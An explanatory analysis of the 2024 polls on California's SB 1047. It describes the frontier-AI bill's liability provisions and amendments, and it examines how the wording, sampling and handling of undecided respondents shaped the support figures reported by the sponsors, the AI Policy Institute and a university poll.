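# Polling on developer liability for catastrophic AI harms in the California SB 1047 debate

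## What SB 1047 would have made developers liable for

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047 after its Senate bill number, would have required companies that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. It would also have let the state's Attorney General sue companies that broke its rules. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

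Supporters and opponents both paid for polls in the months before the veto, and the results ranged from 77% support to 46% opposition. The bill's text changed repeatedly that summer, so readers need to know what it would have done when each poll was taken to judge these figures.

### Author, sponsors and opponents

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. Three outside organizations sponsored it, which in California means they proposed the bill or campaigned for it alongside its author. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI), Economic Security California Action (an economic policy group) and Encode Justice (a youth organization that campaigns on AI).

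Trade associations led the opposition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2024) analysis for a hearing on 18 June listed the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Kohler (2024) summarized their argument that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than how companies develop models, because rules on development would hamper innovation and American competitiveness. CalChamber likewise thought liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm", since a developer cannot foresee or block every misuse.

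The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. Anthropic, a developer the bill would have regulated, gave it measured support after Wiener adopted some of the company's suggested amendments.

The main dates in 2024, from the legislative history on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2024), are these:

- 7 February: Wiener introduces the bill.
- 21 May: the Senate passes it.
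- 20 June and 3 July: amendments from two Assembly committees enter the text.
- 15 August: the Assembly Appropriations Committee approves the bill with further amendments, which enter the text on 19 August.
- 22 August: the Assembly amends the bill for the last time.
- 28 and 29 August: the Assembly passes it, and the Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes.
- 9 September: the bill reaches the governor.
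- 29 September: the governor vetoes it.

### Covered models and critical harms

Here, a developer is the company that trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Businesses that build products on somebody else's finished model and people who use models are not developers.

The bill applied only to developers of "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), where that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned, or further trained, an existing covered model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the thresholds for operations but could not have lowered the dollar amounts. In June 2024 the Assembly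 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power required, so the bill was aimed at models that companies had yet to build.

The duties all concerned one class of event, which the final text called a "critical harm". A covered model had to cause or "materially enable" one of the following:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties as the result;
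- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

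The definitions set no number for "mass casualties", and the last item was open-ended. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gives the example of a bad actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If that person could have built the dangerous model just as easily from scratch, the original developer has not materially enabled the harm and is not liable for it.

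Everyday harms, such as a scam, a deepfake or bad medical advice, fell outside the bill's definition. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected to this exclusion. Kohler quotes her complaint that the bill dealt with "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks". The demonstrable risks she had in mind were misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. Wiener replied that other bills before the legislature addressed many of those.

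### From a broken duty to a court order

Under the final text, a developer's obligations would have begun before training. The developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol" describing the developer's tests, safeguards and conditions for shutting the model down. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol.

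Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. The developer would also have had to get an outside audit every year from 2026, submit an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it.

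SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General bring a civil lawsuit over a breach of any of these duties. The available remedies would have depended on the consequences of the breach.

The bill's own terms did not require an injury before a court could issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. But California's general law still applied, and Calvin notes that this law allows injunctions only for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

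A developer would have faced a civil penalty only if its violation occurred in 2026 or later and either caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For a first violation, the bill would have capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The cap for any later violation was 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. Salaries and other development costs did not count.

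The Attorney General could also have sought monetary damages, punitive damages and legal fees. Damages had no percentage cap, and because the bill's dollar threshold for a critical harm was $500 million, they could have far exceeded the penalty in a catastrophe. It is less clear who would have received the damages, because the June version provided for damages "to persons aggrieved" and the final text dropped those words. Penalties would have gone to a state law enforcement fund.

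A harm would not have had to be a critical harm to trigger a penalty. For example, if a developer neglected its safeguards against cyberattacks and an attacker then used the model to wreck one company's servers, that property damage would have been enough, provided the neglect caused it. "Liability for catastrophes" describes only the risks that developers would have had to guard against.

The bill's enforcement section would have given the Attorney General the power to sue over these safety duties, but it gave injured people no new right to do so. They would have kept any claims they already had, because the bill left existing rights and remedies in place. It would also have voided any contract in which a developer tried to shift its liability under the bill to customers.

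### Fault-based and strict liability

The law assigns responsibility for accidents in two main ways. Under fault-based liability, people pay only for harm that results from their failure to take the care the law requires. A motorist who hits a pedestrian, for example, is normally liable only if the driving was careless. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm no matter how careful they were. In much of the United States, if a tiger escapes and injures someone, its owner is liable even if the cage was well built.

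SB 1047 would have based liability on fault. A developer might test a covered model thoroughly, follow its protocol and match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and a criminal group might still get around the safeguards in a way no expert had anticipated and use the model to black out a city. A strict liability law would make the developer pay for the blackout. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer violated one of its duties, and a court that found that the developer had taken reasonable care would have had no ground for holding it liable for the attack.

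The bill listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive" to that judgment: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk of critical harms. A few duties applied regardless of how much care the developer took. For example, a developer that never published its protocol would have violated the bill whatever its reasons, but a penalty would still have required that this failure cause harm or imminent danger.

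California law already required reasonable care. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), in its analysis of the March version, cited section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued that the bill largely clarified what this existing duty meant for the biggest developers. That is a fair description of the standard of care, but the audits, published protocols, state power to sue and penalties tied to training costs were new.

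The standard would have been hardest to apply to open models, which anyone can download and modify. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might have found it unreasonable to release a dangerous model openly, but it might have reached the same result under existing negligence law.

Short descriptions of the bill tended to lose the distinction between taking reasonable care to prevent harm and guaranteeing that none occurs. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024), a Bloomberg report on the Assembly vote, opened by describing a bill that required companies "to make sure their technology doesn’t cause major harm". A poll question has about as much room as the first sentence of a news story, and respondents who hear "make sure" are judging a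 different law from those who hear "reasonable care".

### How the text changed

The spring versions of the bill let a developer exempt a model from most of the duties by deciding, before training it, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber called this a catch-22, because a developer would have to test a model to know what it could do, and could not test it before it existed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June, which made every covered model subject to all the duties.

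The table compares three later versions of the bill on the most disputed provisions. The June column uses the committee's analysis and the wording that the California Legislature marked for deletion in its 3 July print. The July column uses the new wording in that print, and the August column uses the text that both houses passed.

| Provision | 20 June | 3 July | As passed, 28–29 August |
|---|---|---|---|
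| Frontier Model Division | New state office under a five-member board | Same | No division; a nine-member board oversees the work of an existing agency |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Same | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Perjury | Developer certifies compliance under penalty of perjury | Same | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
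| Civil penalty before any harm | Available for violations from 2026 | Same | Only if the violation poses an imminent risk or threat |
| Injunction before any harm | Only for an imminent risk or threat | Same | No such condition in the bill; general law on injunctions applies |

The July amendments changed the definition of critical harm more than they changed enforcement. In the June version, for example, a model's autonomous conduct counted as critical harm only if it amounted to a serious or violent felony. The July version covered any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if the model committed it with limited human oversight and it did enough damage.

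Most of the August column comes from Wiener's mid-August amendments. Before the amendments, the Frontier Model Division would have received developers' certifications, issued guidance and advised the Attorney General. CalChamber (2024) had attacked its "ambiguous and ambitious purview" in April. Under the amended bill, the existing Government Operations Agency would have taken over the division's main tasks, and developers would have sent their documents to the Attorney General.

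The perjury clause drew more controversy than its likely effect warranted. Perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so the clause covered lies in a certification, not honest mistakes or a model's later behavior. Y Combinator, which funds startups, nevertheless promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. After the clause was removed, the bill created no new criminal liability, though lying to the state in such a document remained unlawful under existing law.

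"Reasonable assurance" was a less familiar standard than reasonable care, and probably more demanding. The July text stated that the phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but critics said it obliged developers to prove that their models were safe. Brookings judged that the switch to reasonable care probably made the standard more predictable, because courts have applied it for centuries, but somewhat less rigorous.

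The final text of SB 1047 let the Attorney General sue a developer for any violation, but it allowed civil penalties only if there was harm or an imminent risk of it. The July version had put a similar condition on injunctions, which the August version removed. The state could therefore still ask a court to order better preparation before any harm occurred, but it could no longer fine a developer merely for careless preparation. Brookings called this change to pre-harm enforcement the most significant amendment and wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred, which the final text does not support.

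Pollsters asked about the bill from May to September. A question that mentioned a new state division or a perjury clause was accurate in July but out of date by September, because amendments in August had removed both provisions. Polls conducted around the middle of August are harder to judge, since the amendments became public on 15 August but did not enter the official text until 19 August.

### Reading a poll about an unfamiliar bill

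A pollster's main record of a survey is its topline, a document that gives the wording of each question and its overall result. Press releases usually quote one or two numbers from it.

The margin of error measures how far a poll result might differ from the true figure because of random sampling alone. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives a certain answer, the usual formula at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With an even split, the margin is about plus or minus 3 percentage points for 1,000 respondents and a little over 4 for 500. Results for a subgroup, such as the 100 youngest respondents, can be off by nearly 10 points. Comparing two polls combines their sampling errors, so two surveys of 1,000 people each can differ by about 4 points through chance. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain differences of 20 or 30 points between polls on the same bill.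 The margin of error does not account for slanted questions or samples that leave out certain kinds of people.

An online panel consists of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster picks a mix that resembles the population, then weights the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that age, education, race and past vote match known totals. Panels are fast and cheap, but their members are volunteers, and weighting cannot correct for traits the pollster did not measure. One such trait is comfort with technology, which could matter in a survey about AI.

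For a voter-file sample, the pollster draws names from the official list of registered voters and contacts those people by phone, text or email. The file shows how often each person has voted, so the pollster need not rely on people's own accounts of whether they vote, but most of the people contacted never respond. The two kinds of poll may also cover different groups, and all adults, registered voters and likely voters do not always agree.

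How a poll treats "not sure" answers can matter more than any of this. Most people have never heard of most state bills, and SB 1047 dealt with a technical subject. Respondents who first learn of a bill from the survey have only the pollster's description to go on, so wording that pushes them toward a particular answer has an unusually strong effect.

In an imaginary survey of 1,000 people, 400 support a bill, 200 oppose it and 400 are not sure. Support is 40% overall and 67% among the 600 with an opinion. Without a "not sure" option, support would be 60% if the undecided split evenly, and 80% if they all followed a description that made the bill sound attractive. If they all followed one that made it sound harmful, opposition would be 60%.

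## The sponsors' polls: David Binder Research in May 2024 and YouGov in September 2024

Sponsors of SB 1047 paid for two polls on the bill, one before the summer's amendments and one after the legislature passed it. Each found that almost four in five voters supported the bill. Respondents in both polls heard or read nearly the same three-sentence description, which mentioned catastrophes and the Attorney General but did not use the word "liable".

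### Who paid and who answered

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned the first poll, according to The American Prospect. David Binder Research's summary memo, *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), covers interviews with 800 Californians from 18 to 22 May, the week the Senate voted on the bill. The firm took names from the voter file, chose people by their voting history and screened for those likely to vote in November. Respondents answered in English or Spanish, some by cell phone or landline and others online after an email or text message.

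Support was 82% among Democrats and 73% among both Republicans and independents. The memo gives no figure for opposition, so the 23% who did not express support could have been opponents, undecided, or a mixture. The memo alone is therefore not enough to calculate support among those with an opinion.

The firm then gave respondents more information about the bill's "core provisions" and asked again, and support rose from 77% to 82%. Because the same people answered both times, the rise is less subject to sampling error than a difference between two separate polls. But the memo does not reproduce that information, and it reports no measure of support after respondents heard arguments against the bill. Support at this stage ranged from 82% among white and African American voters to 87% among Asian American and Pacific Islander voters, a difference that chance could easily produce in subgroups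 of a sample this size.

Two other results concerned AI companies and regulation in general. Most voters (66%) did not trust technology companies developing AI to focus adequately on safety, while 25% did and 10% were unsure. And 86% called developing AI safety regulations an important priority for California, including 61% who called it very important. Respondents rated AI regulation by itself, without ranking it against housing or crime, so the 86% is weak evidence of how much the issue would matter in an election.

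Economic Security Project Action, the national organization to which Economic Security California Action belongs, hired YouGov to conduct the second poll. YouGov surveyed registered voters across the United States from its online panel and weighted the answers by gender, age, race, education, region and 2020 presidential vote. The topline, Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), gives both questions in full.

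| | David Binder Research | YouGov |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | 18–22 May | 11–13 September |
| Respondents | 800 likely voters in California | 1,136 registered voters nationwide |
| Source of sample | Voter file | Online panel |
| Margin of error | ±3.5 points | ±3.1 points |
| Strongly support | 55% | 54% |
| Total support | 77% | 78% |
| Total opposition | Not in the memo | 12% |
| Not sure | Not in the memo | 10% |

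The two polls calculated their margins of error slightly differently. The Binder memo reports 3.5 points, which matches the formula for a simple random sample of 800 people. The same formula gives 2.9 points for YouGov's sample of 1,136, but YouGov reported 3.1 because it allowed for the extra uncertainty that weighting adds.

The two totals are a point apart, well within sampling error, even though the polls differed in season, method and geography. An unusual sample is therefore unlikely to explain the high support in either poll. One would also expect similar totals if most respondents knew little about the bill beforehand and were reacting to the same description.

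### The shared description

Respondents first learned that the measure would require California companies building "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" to test them for safety risks before release. A company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" if testing showed that a system could be used to cause "catastrophic harm to society", for example by disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons. A company that failed to test or to add safeguards "could be held accountable by the Attorney General of California".

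YouGov changed "proposal" to "bill" and added a comma. It also added an opening sentence telling respondents that the California legislature had recently passed the bill and that it "could have national impacts" because so many AI companies are based in the state. That gave voters in other states a reason to have a view on the bill, though few of them had probably followed the debate. YouGov then asked for their opinion based on what they had "heard about this bill", which for most people probably meant the paragraph they had just read.

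The short description of the bill was mostly accurate. It said a company would be answerable for failing to take reasonable precautions, so respondents were judging fault-based rules rather than a guarantee that nothing would go wrong. The description became more accurate as the bill changed. In May the bill still contained the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, which the description didn't mention. By September the legislature had removed both and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which is closer to the description's "reasonable safeguards".

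The description referred to "California companies", but SB 1047 would have applied to developers doing business in California, wherever they were headquartered. It also omitted how severe a critical harm had to be, so a cyberattack that interrupted banking for an hour might have fitted the description without meeting the bill's definition.

The description also left out the annual audits, the requirement to be able to shut a model down, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which some voters might have found excessive. It also didn't mention that the bill covered only the most expensive models. That fact might have reassured people worried about small companies, so the omissions did not all favor the sponsors.

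The choice of examples probably raised support. All three were frightening, and they came immediately before the safeguards meant to prevent them. Respondents heard nothing about what compliance would cost, whether the safeguards would work or why anyone opposed the bill, so to say no they had to come up with their own objection.

### Being "held accountable" and being liable

The description tied accountability to a company's failure to test or add safeguards, whether or not a catastrophe had happened. It did not specify what the Attorney General could do, so respondents might have imagined a warning, a fine, a court order, a lawsuit for billions of dollars or a criminal charge.

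Under the wording of both polls, the Attorney General could hold a developer accountable for skipping its safety tests and releasing a model, even if the model never hurt anyone. People who supported the description were therefore endorsing some form of pre-harm enforcement, though not necessarily the limited form in the final bill.

Suppose a second developer tests carelessly, and criminals use its model to black out a state for a week. Respondents could reasonably infer that this developer would face some consequence for failing in its duties. But catastrophe liability concerns who pays for the damage, and neither pollster asked whether the developer should pay for all of it, part of it, or only a fine.

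The description gave respondents no reason to consider a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution, so the 77% and 78% figures are not evidence of public support for strict liability.

CalChamber argued that liability should rest with the person who misuses a model. The results are weak evidence that voters did not regard misuse by others as a complete excuse for the developer. The sponsors' description referred to systems that "could be used to" cause catastrophic harm, which includes misuse by other people, and more than three-quarters of respondents still wanted duties for the company. The evidence is weak because the pollsters did not ask whether liability should rest with the misuser instead. Someone can want developers to build in safeguards and also think that the attacker should be liable for the attack.

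The Binder poll's finding on distrust has a similar limit. If two-thirds of voters doubt that companies left alone will pay enough attention to safety, that helps explain why they want outside checks on them. The finding does not show whether voters would prefer lawsuits after a disaster, inspections before one, or a licensing agency.

### The 80% headline

In its second question, YouGov told respondents that the bill was heading to Governor Newsom, who had until 30 September to sign or veto it, and asked whether he should "sign it or reject it". Those were the only two answers available, and 80% chose "sign it" while 20% chose "reject it". The sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, led with the 80% figure in its press release of 18 September, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

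The 80% who answered "sign it" was slightly more than the 78% who had just supported the bill. But only 90% had given an opinion on the first question, so supporters made up 87% of those with an opinion (78 divided by 90). If the undecided had split in the same proportion when they had to choose, about 87% of the whole sample would have answered "sign it", rather than 80%.

The totals moved like this:

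| | First question | Second question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support / sign it | 78% | 80% | +2 |
| Oppose / reject it | 12% | 20% | +8 |
| Not sure | 10% | Not offered | −10 |

If everyone with an opinion kept it, only a fifth of the undecided chose "sign it" and the rest chose "reject it". The totals would be the same if, for example, the undecided had split evenly and a net 3% of the sample had moved from supporting the bill to wanting it rejected. The topline does not show how each person answered both questions, so readers cannot tell which happened. People who are unsure about a new law may prefer to leave things as they are. Some supporters may also have liked the idea of the bill but hesitated to tell another state's governor to sign it.

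Offering only two answers is defensible, because Newsom himself had to decide one way or the other (a bill he ignored would have become law), and a forced choice can reveal which way undecided people lean. But it also makes unsure people look convinced. In July, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that polls on AI and advocates regulating it, asked Californians whether Newsom should sign or veto the bill and let them answer "not sure". AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) shows 52% for signing, 14% for a veto and 34% unsure. Excluding the unsure respondents would have raised support for signing to 79%.

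The press release made the results sound a little stronger in other ways. Its title called the 80% "support for SB 1047", although support was 78%. Its subtitle described the support as "bipartisan", but neither the release nor the topline breaks the YouGov answers down by party. The release also put distrust of technology companies in the Binder poll at "over two-thirds", when the figure was 66%. Correcting these small slips would still leave a large majority in favor.

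### Latino voters in California

The same release cited a third result, from question 34 of a Latino Community Foundation poll, showing 75% support for SB 1047 among California's Latino voters. The foundation, which supports Latino-led community groups, did not sponsor the bill. The Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund and the California Community Foundation paid for the survey.

BSP Research, a Latino-owned polling firm, interviewed 902 voters online and by telephone, in English or Spanish. It weighted the results to match census surveys and reported a margin of error of 3.3 points. The Latino Community Foundation's own September announcement, *On the Heels of the Harris-Trump Presidential Debate* (2024), did not mention SB 1047. It reported that eight in ten respondents would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI to make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy". That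 wording favors the candidate, because few people want AI to be unsafe.

Neither the announcement nor the sponsor's release gives the wording of question 34, so it is unclear whether the 75% were thinking about liability, safety tests or regulation in general. The Binder memo reports 83% support among Latino voters, but that figure comes from only part of a sample of 800, after respondents had received the extra information. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show that Latino support fell over the summer.

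Other answers from the same poll suggest more mixed feelings about AI. Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?* reports that 56% called AI "just a new tool" and the other 44% called it a bad idea that would eliminate jobs. These figures include no undecided group, and someone could easily believe that AI is a useful tool that will also eliminate jobs. Respondents overwhelmingly named the cost of living, housing, and jobs and the economy as the country's top issues.

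### A plain description or both sides

The sponsors' approach has a reasonable defense. A poll about a bill should tell people what the bill does, and some arguments against SB 1047 relied on false claims about it. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, accused a few wealthy technology companies of spreading "fear and false information". Brookings found that opponents had misrepresented which developers the bill covered and how its shutdown requirement worked. Repeating such claims for balance may leave respondents with a less accurate idea of the bill than a short summary would.

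However, a pollster can include an opposing argument without including a false one. People could reasonably disagree about whether the bill's costs to developers would slow research or discourage companies from releasing open models, and voters would have heard such arguments in any real campaign. A Democratic strategist with no ties to the bill told The American Prospect that AIPI's wording was "a much fairer question" than CalChamber's because AIPI had at least tried to present both sides. The sponsors' polls would not meet that standard. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* explains that criticism of earlier polls on the bill led AIPI to write one with an economist who opposed the bill.

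A university poll from the same month, which neither side of the debate paid for, offers a rough check on the sponsors' numbers. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) and two California State universities surveyed 1,685 likely California voters from 12 to 25 September, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. USC's *State poll* (2024) reports that 56.9% supported SB 1047 and 14.7% opposed it. It describes the bill only as requiring developers of advanced AI models to adopt safety measures.

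Support in the university poll was about 20 points lower than in either of the sponsors' polls, far more than sampling error would explain. Opposition was within 3 points of YouGov's 12%. The share taking neither side differed much more, at 28% in the university poll and 10% in YouGov's. The polls differed in more than their wording, but this pattern is consistent with the sponsors' description of the bill persuading people who would otherwise have had no opinion. Among the university's respondents who took a side, 79% supported the bill.

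## The AI Policy Institute's polls of July and August 2024

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled Californians on SB 1047 three times between early July and late August 2024. Support was 59% in the first poll, 65% in the second and 70% in the third. All three figures are below the 77% and 78% in the sponsors' polls. Unlike the sponsors, AIPI gave respondents arguments against the bill as well as for it.

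Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) to advocate oversight of AI's catastrophic risks. AIPI's release on the July poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, ends with the group's aims. Two of its aims are to "pressure lawmakers to take action" by showing them how Americans feel about AI, and to fill the need for an organization that can "both gauge and shape public opinion". AIPI therefore had a reason to want the poll to show high support for regulation, but it published the full July questionnaire, so anyone can check the questions it asked.

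The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) interviewed 1,000 Californians through online panels on 9 July and another 1,000 on 4 and 5 August. *Poll*, the August release, gives no figure for "not sure", so the table lists the remainder after subtracting support and opposition from 100%.

| | 9 July | 4–5 August |
|---|---|---|
| Support the bill | 59% | 65% |
| Oppose it | 20% | 25% |
| Not sure | 22% | 10% |
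| Support among Democrats | 71% | 72% |
| Support among independents | 51% | 62% |
| Support among Republicans | 44% | 57% |
| Margin of error | ±5.2 points | ±4.9 points |

The 70% figure comes from a poll that The American Prospect called "just-released" on 28 August. It had a margin of error of 4.2 points, and its main question opened with the same sentence as the July poll's.

### What AIPI told respondents

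That sentence described a law that would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make them liable "if their models cause catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions". This is a fair summary of fault-based liability. It remained accurate after the August amendments because it mentioned neither the Frontier Model Division nor the perjury clause.

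In July, respondents then read that supporters feared people would use powerful future models for cyberattacks or to help develop biological weapons, and thought California had to make sure developers took precautions. They also read that opponents believed the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape and push companies out of the state, with small and open-source developers hit hardest. The opponents' case was slightly longer (55 words to 47).

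The two cases were less equal in content. The supporters' warning about biological weapons is more alarming than the opponents' warning about red tape. AIPI also used part of the opponents' case for their complaint that supporters were "fear mongering", which is an accusation more than a reason to vote no. It left out the objection most relevant to liability, that the person who misuses a model should answer for the damage. On the other hand, AIPI repeated the worry about small developers without mentioning that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train.

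AIPI asked the main question first, so the later ones could not influence the answers. Near the end of the survey, it repeated the arguments and asked which side respondents agreed with more. Supporters had the agreement of 57% and opponents 16%, with 27% unsure. AIPI also asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without a "not sure" option. Although 20% had opposed the bill, 14% called it too aggressive. So at least 6% of the sample opposed the bill but considered it just right or not aggressive enough. Some of them may have wanted a tougher law, and others may have answered carelessly.

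### The question on catastrophe liability

After the main question, AIPI asked about eight elements of the bill one at a time. The table ranks them by overall support, and the last three columns show support by party.

| Element of the bill | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures against hazardous capabilities | 74% | 5% | 20% | 83% | 66% | 66% |
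| Cybersecurity, testing and safety protocols | 73% | 9% | 18% | 83% | 61% | 66% |
| Emergency shutdown capability | 73% | 6% | 20% | 79% | 67% | 70% |
| Liability for catastrophic harms | 70% | 9% | 20% | 80% | 60% | 63% |
| Tests for catastrophic capabilities | 67% | 11% | 22% | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Cloud providers track who builds models | 59% | 11% | 31% | 70% | 47% | 49% |
| Public cloud computing platform | 54% | 11% | 35% | 64% | 43% | 46% |
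| Frontier Model Division | 53% | 13% | 34% | 68% | 43% | 36% |

Liability ranked fourth in support, 4 points behind the most popular element. Among respondents with an opinion, 89% supported it. The elements that would have set up a public body or service, or given cloud companies new duties, had the least support, mostly because more people were unsure about them.

Democrats and Republicans were closer on liability than on the bill. Support for SB 1047 was 27 points higher among Democrats, while support for liability was 17 points higher. Since 63% of Republicans supported liability and 44% supported the bill, at least 19% of Republicans supported liability but not the bill that would have imposed it. Opposition was highest among independents, at 18%, compared with 12% among Republicans and 3% among Democrats.

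The liability item read, "Hold developers of large models liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models." Because it contains no condition about precautions, taken literally it covers even a developer that took reasonable care, which is closer to strict liability than the bill was.

Respondents may not have taken the item literally. A few minutes earlier they had read that liability would apply to developers who "did not take appropriate precautions", and AIPI presented the item as part of that same bill, so some of them probably assumed that the same condition applied. Others may never have considered the case of a careful developer, because the word "catastrophic" suggests that somebody must have been at fault. The 70% is probably a mix of people who wanted strict liability, people who wanted fault-based liability and people who had not thought about the difference.

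"Caused by" is also vague. The bill covered models that "materially enable" a critical harm, for example by giving a terrorist usable instructions for a weapon. Some respondents might think the model caused the resulting attack, but others might blame only the terrorist and so read the item as narrower than the bill.

In July, 70% supported liability with no condition stated, while 59% supported a bill that made liability depend on a lack of precautions, although one might expect the condition to increase support. But the main question, about the bill, also covered safety tests and came with opposing arguments, while the liability question stood alone. People often like the parts of a bill more than the whole when nobody tells them the drawbacks of the parts. To find out how many Californians supported strict liability, AIPI would have had to ask half the sample about a developer that had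 taken every reasonable precaution and the other half about one that had not.

In August, 80% supported liability for catastrophic harms "potentially caused by AI", as the release paraphrases the item. After the veto, an opinion piece in The Guardian described the core of SB 1047 as liability for developers that "didn't take appropriate safety measures" and added that at least 80% of California voters had supported these provisions in an August poll. This describes the bill accurately, but it ties the 80% to a condition about safety measures that is absent from both the July item and the August release.

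### Tech workers

The AI Policy Institute announced in the title of its July release that tech workers supported the bill. Among respondents who worked in the tech industry, 64% supported it and 17% opposed it, compared with 58% and 20% of everyone else. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies, put the 64% figure in the first paragraph of *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) and introduced it with the word "notably". When the Assembly passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that tech workers were "even more likely than members of the general public to support the bill".

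The subgroup was too small to support that comparison. The AI Policy Institute's crosstabs, which break down the answers by group, do not give the number of tech workers, but readers can estimate it from the percentages. Support for the Frontier Model Division was 71% among tech workers, 51% among everyone else and 53% overall. The overall figure is a tenth of the way from 51 to 71, so tech workers made up roughly a tenth of the weighted sample. Rounding makes an estimate from one question imprecise, but the other questions narrow the range to between about 7% and 14%, or roughly 70 to 140 people.

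A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 8 to 12 points. AIPI's weighting made the July results less precise than that, and if it affected tech workers' results as much as everyone else's, their margin was about 14 to 20 points. A 6-point difference from the rest of the public means very little with a margin that wide. The answers were also uneven, with 64% of tech workers wanting Newsom to sign the bill but 46% wanting their own legislators to vote for it. The poll is reasonable evidence that tech workers were not overwhelmingly hostile to SB 1047, though most people counted as working in tech do not train AI models.

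AIPI's release also misreported tech workers' support for liability as 60%, while the crosstabs show 73%. The 60% is their support for testing for catastrophic capabilities, which was the next question. For that question, the release reported 73% support overall and 70% among tech workers, but those figures match the results for emergency shutdown. The topline shows 67% overall support for testing. Somebody apparently copied numbers from the wrong rows. The mistakes did not all help AIPI's case, since the liability error understated tech workers' support.

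### Why support rose between July and August

Sampling error alone could explain the 6-point rise in support for the bill, because both polls were less precise than their 1,000 interviews suggest.

Solving the margin-of-error formula for the number of respondents, n, with an even split and AIPI's July margin of 5.2 points, gives

n = 0.9604 / 0.052² ≈ 355.

A poll's effective sample is the size of a simple random sample with the same margin of error. Weighting made AIPI's effective sample nearly two-thirds smaller than its actual sample. In early August, it was 400. By the same calculation, YouGov's September poll for the sponsors had an effective sample of about 1,000 from 1,136 interviews.

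For the change between July and early August, the combined margin is

√(5.2² + 4.9²) ≈ 7.1 points.

The rise from 59% to 65% is smaller than that, so two polls like these could easily have differed by 6 points even if opinion had not changed.

The fall in "not sure" answers, from 22% to 10%, is much too large to be chance. Leaving those people out gives a different picture of the trend:

| | 9 July | 4–5 August |
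|---|---|---|
| Support plus opposition | 79% | 90% |
| Support among those with an opinion | 59 / 79 = 75% | 65 / 90 = 72% |

Among respondents with an opinion, support was 3 points lower in August than in July, which is also within sampling error. Among all respondents, support rose by 6 points and opposition by 5, so the people who were no longer unsure had divided almost evenly, and the bill's lead was about the same as in July.

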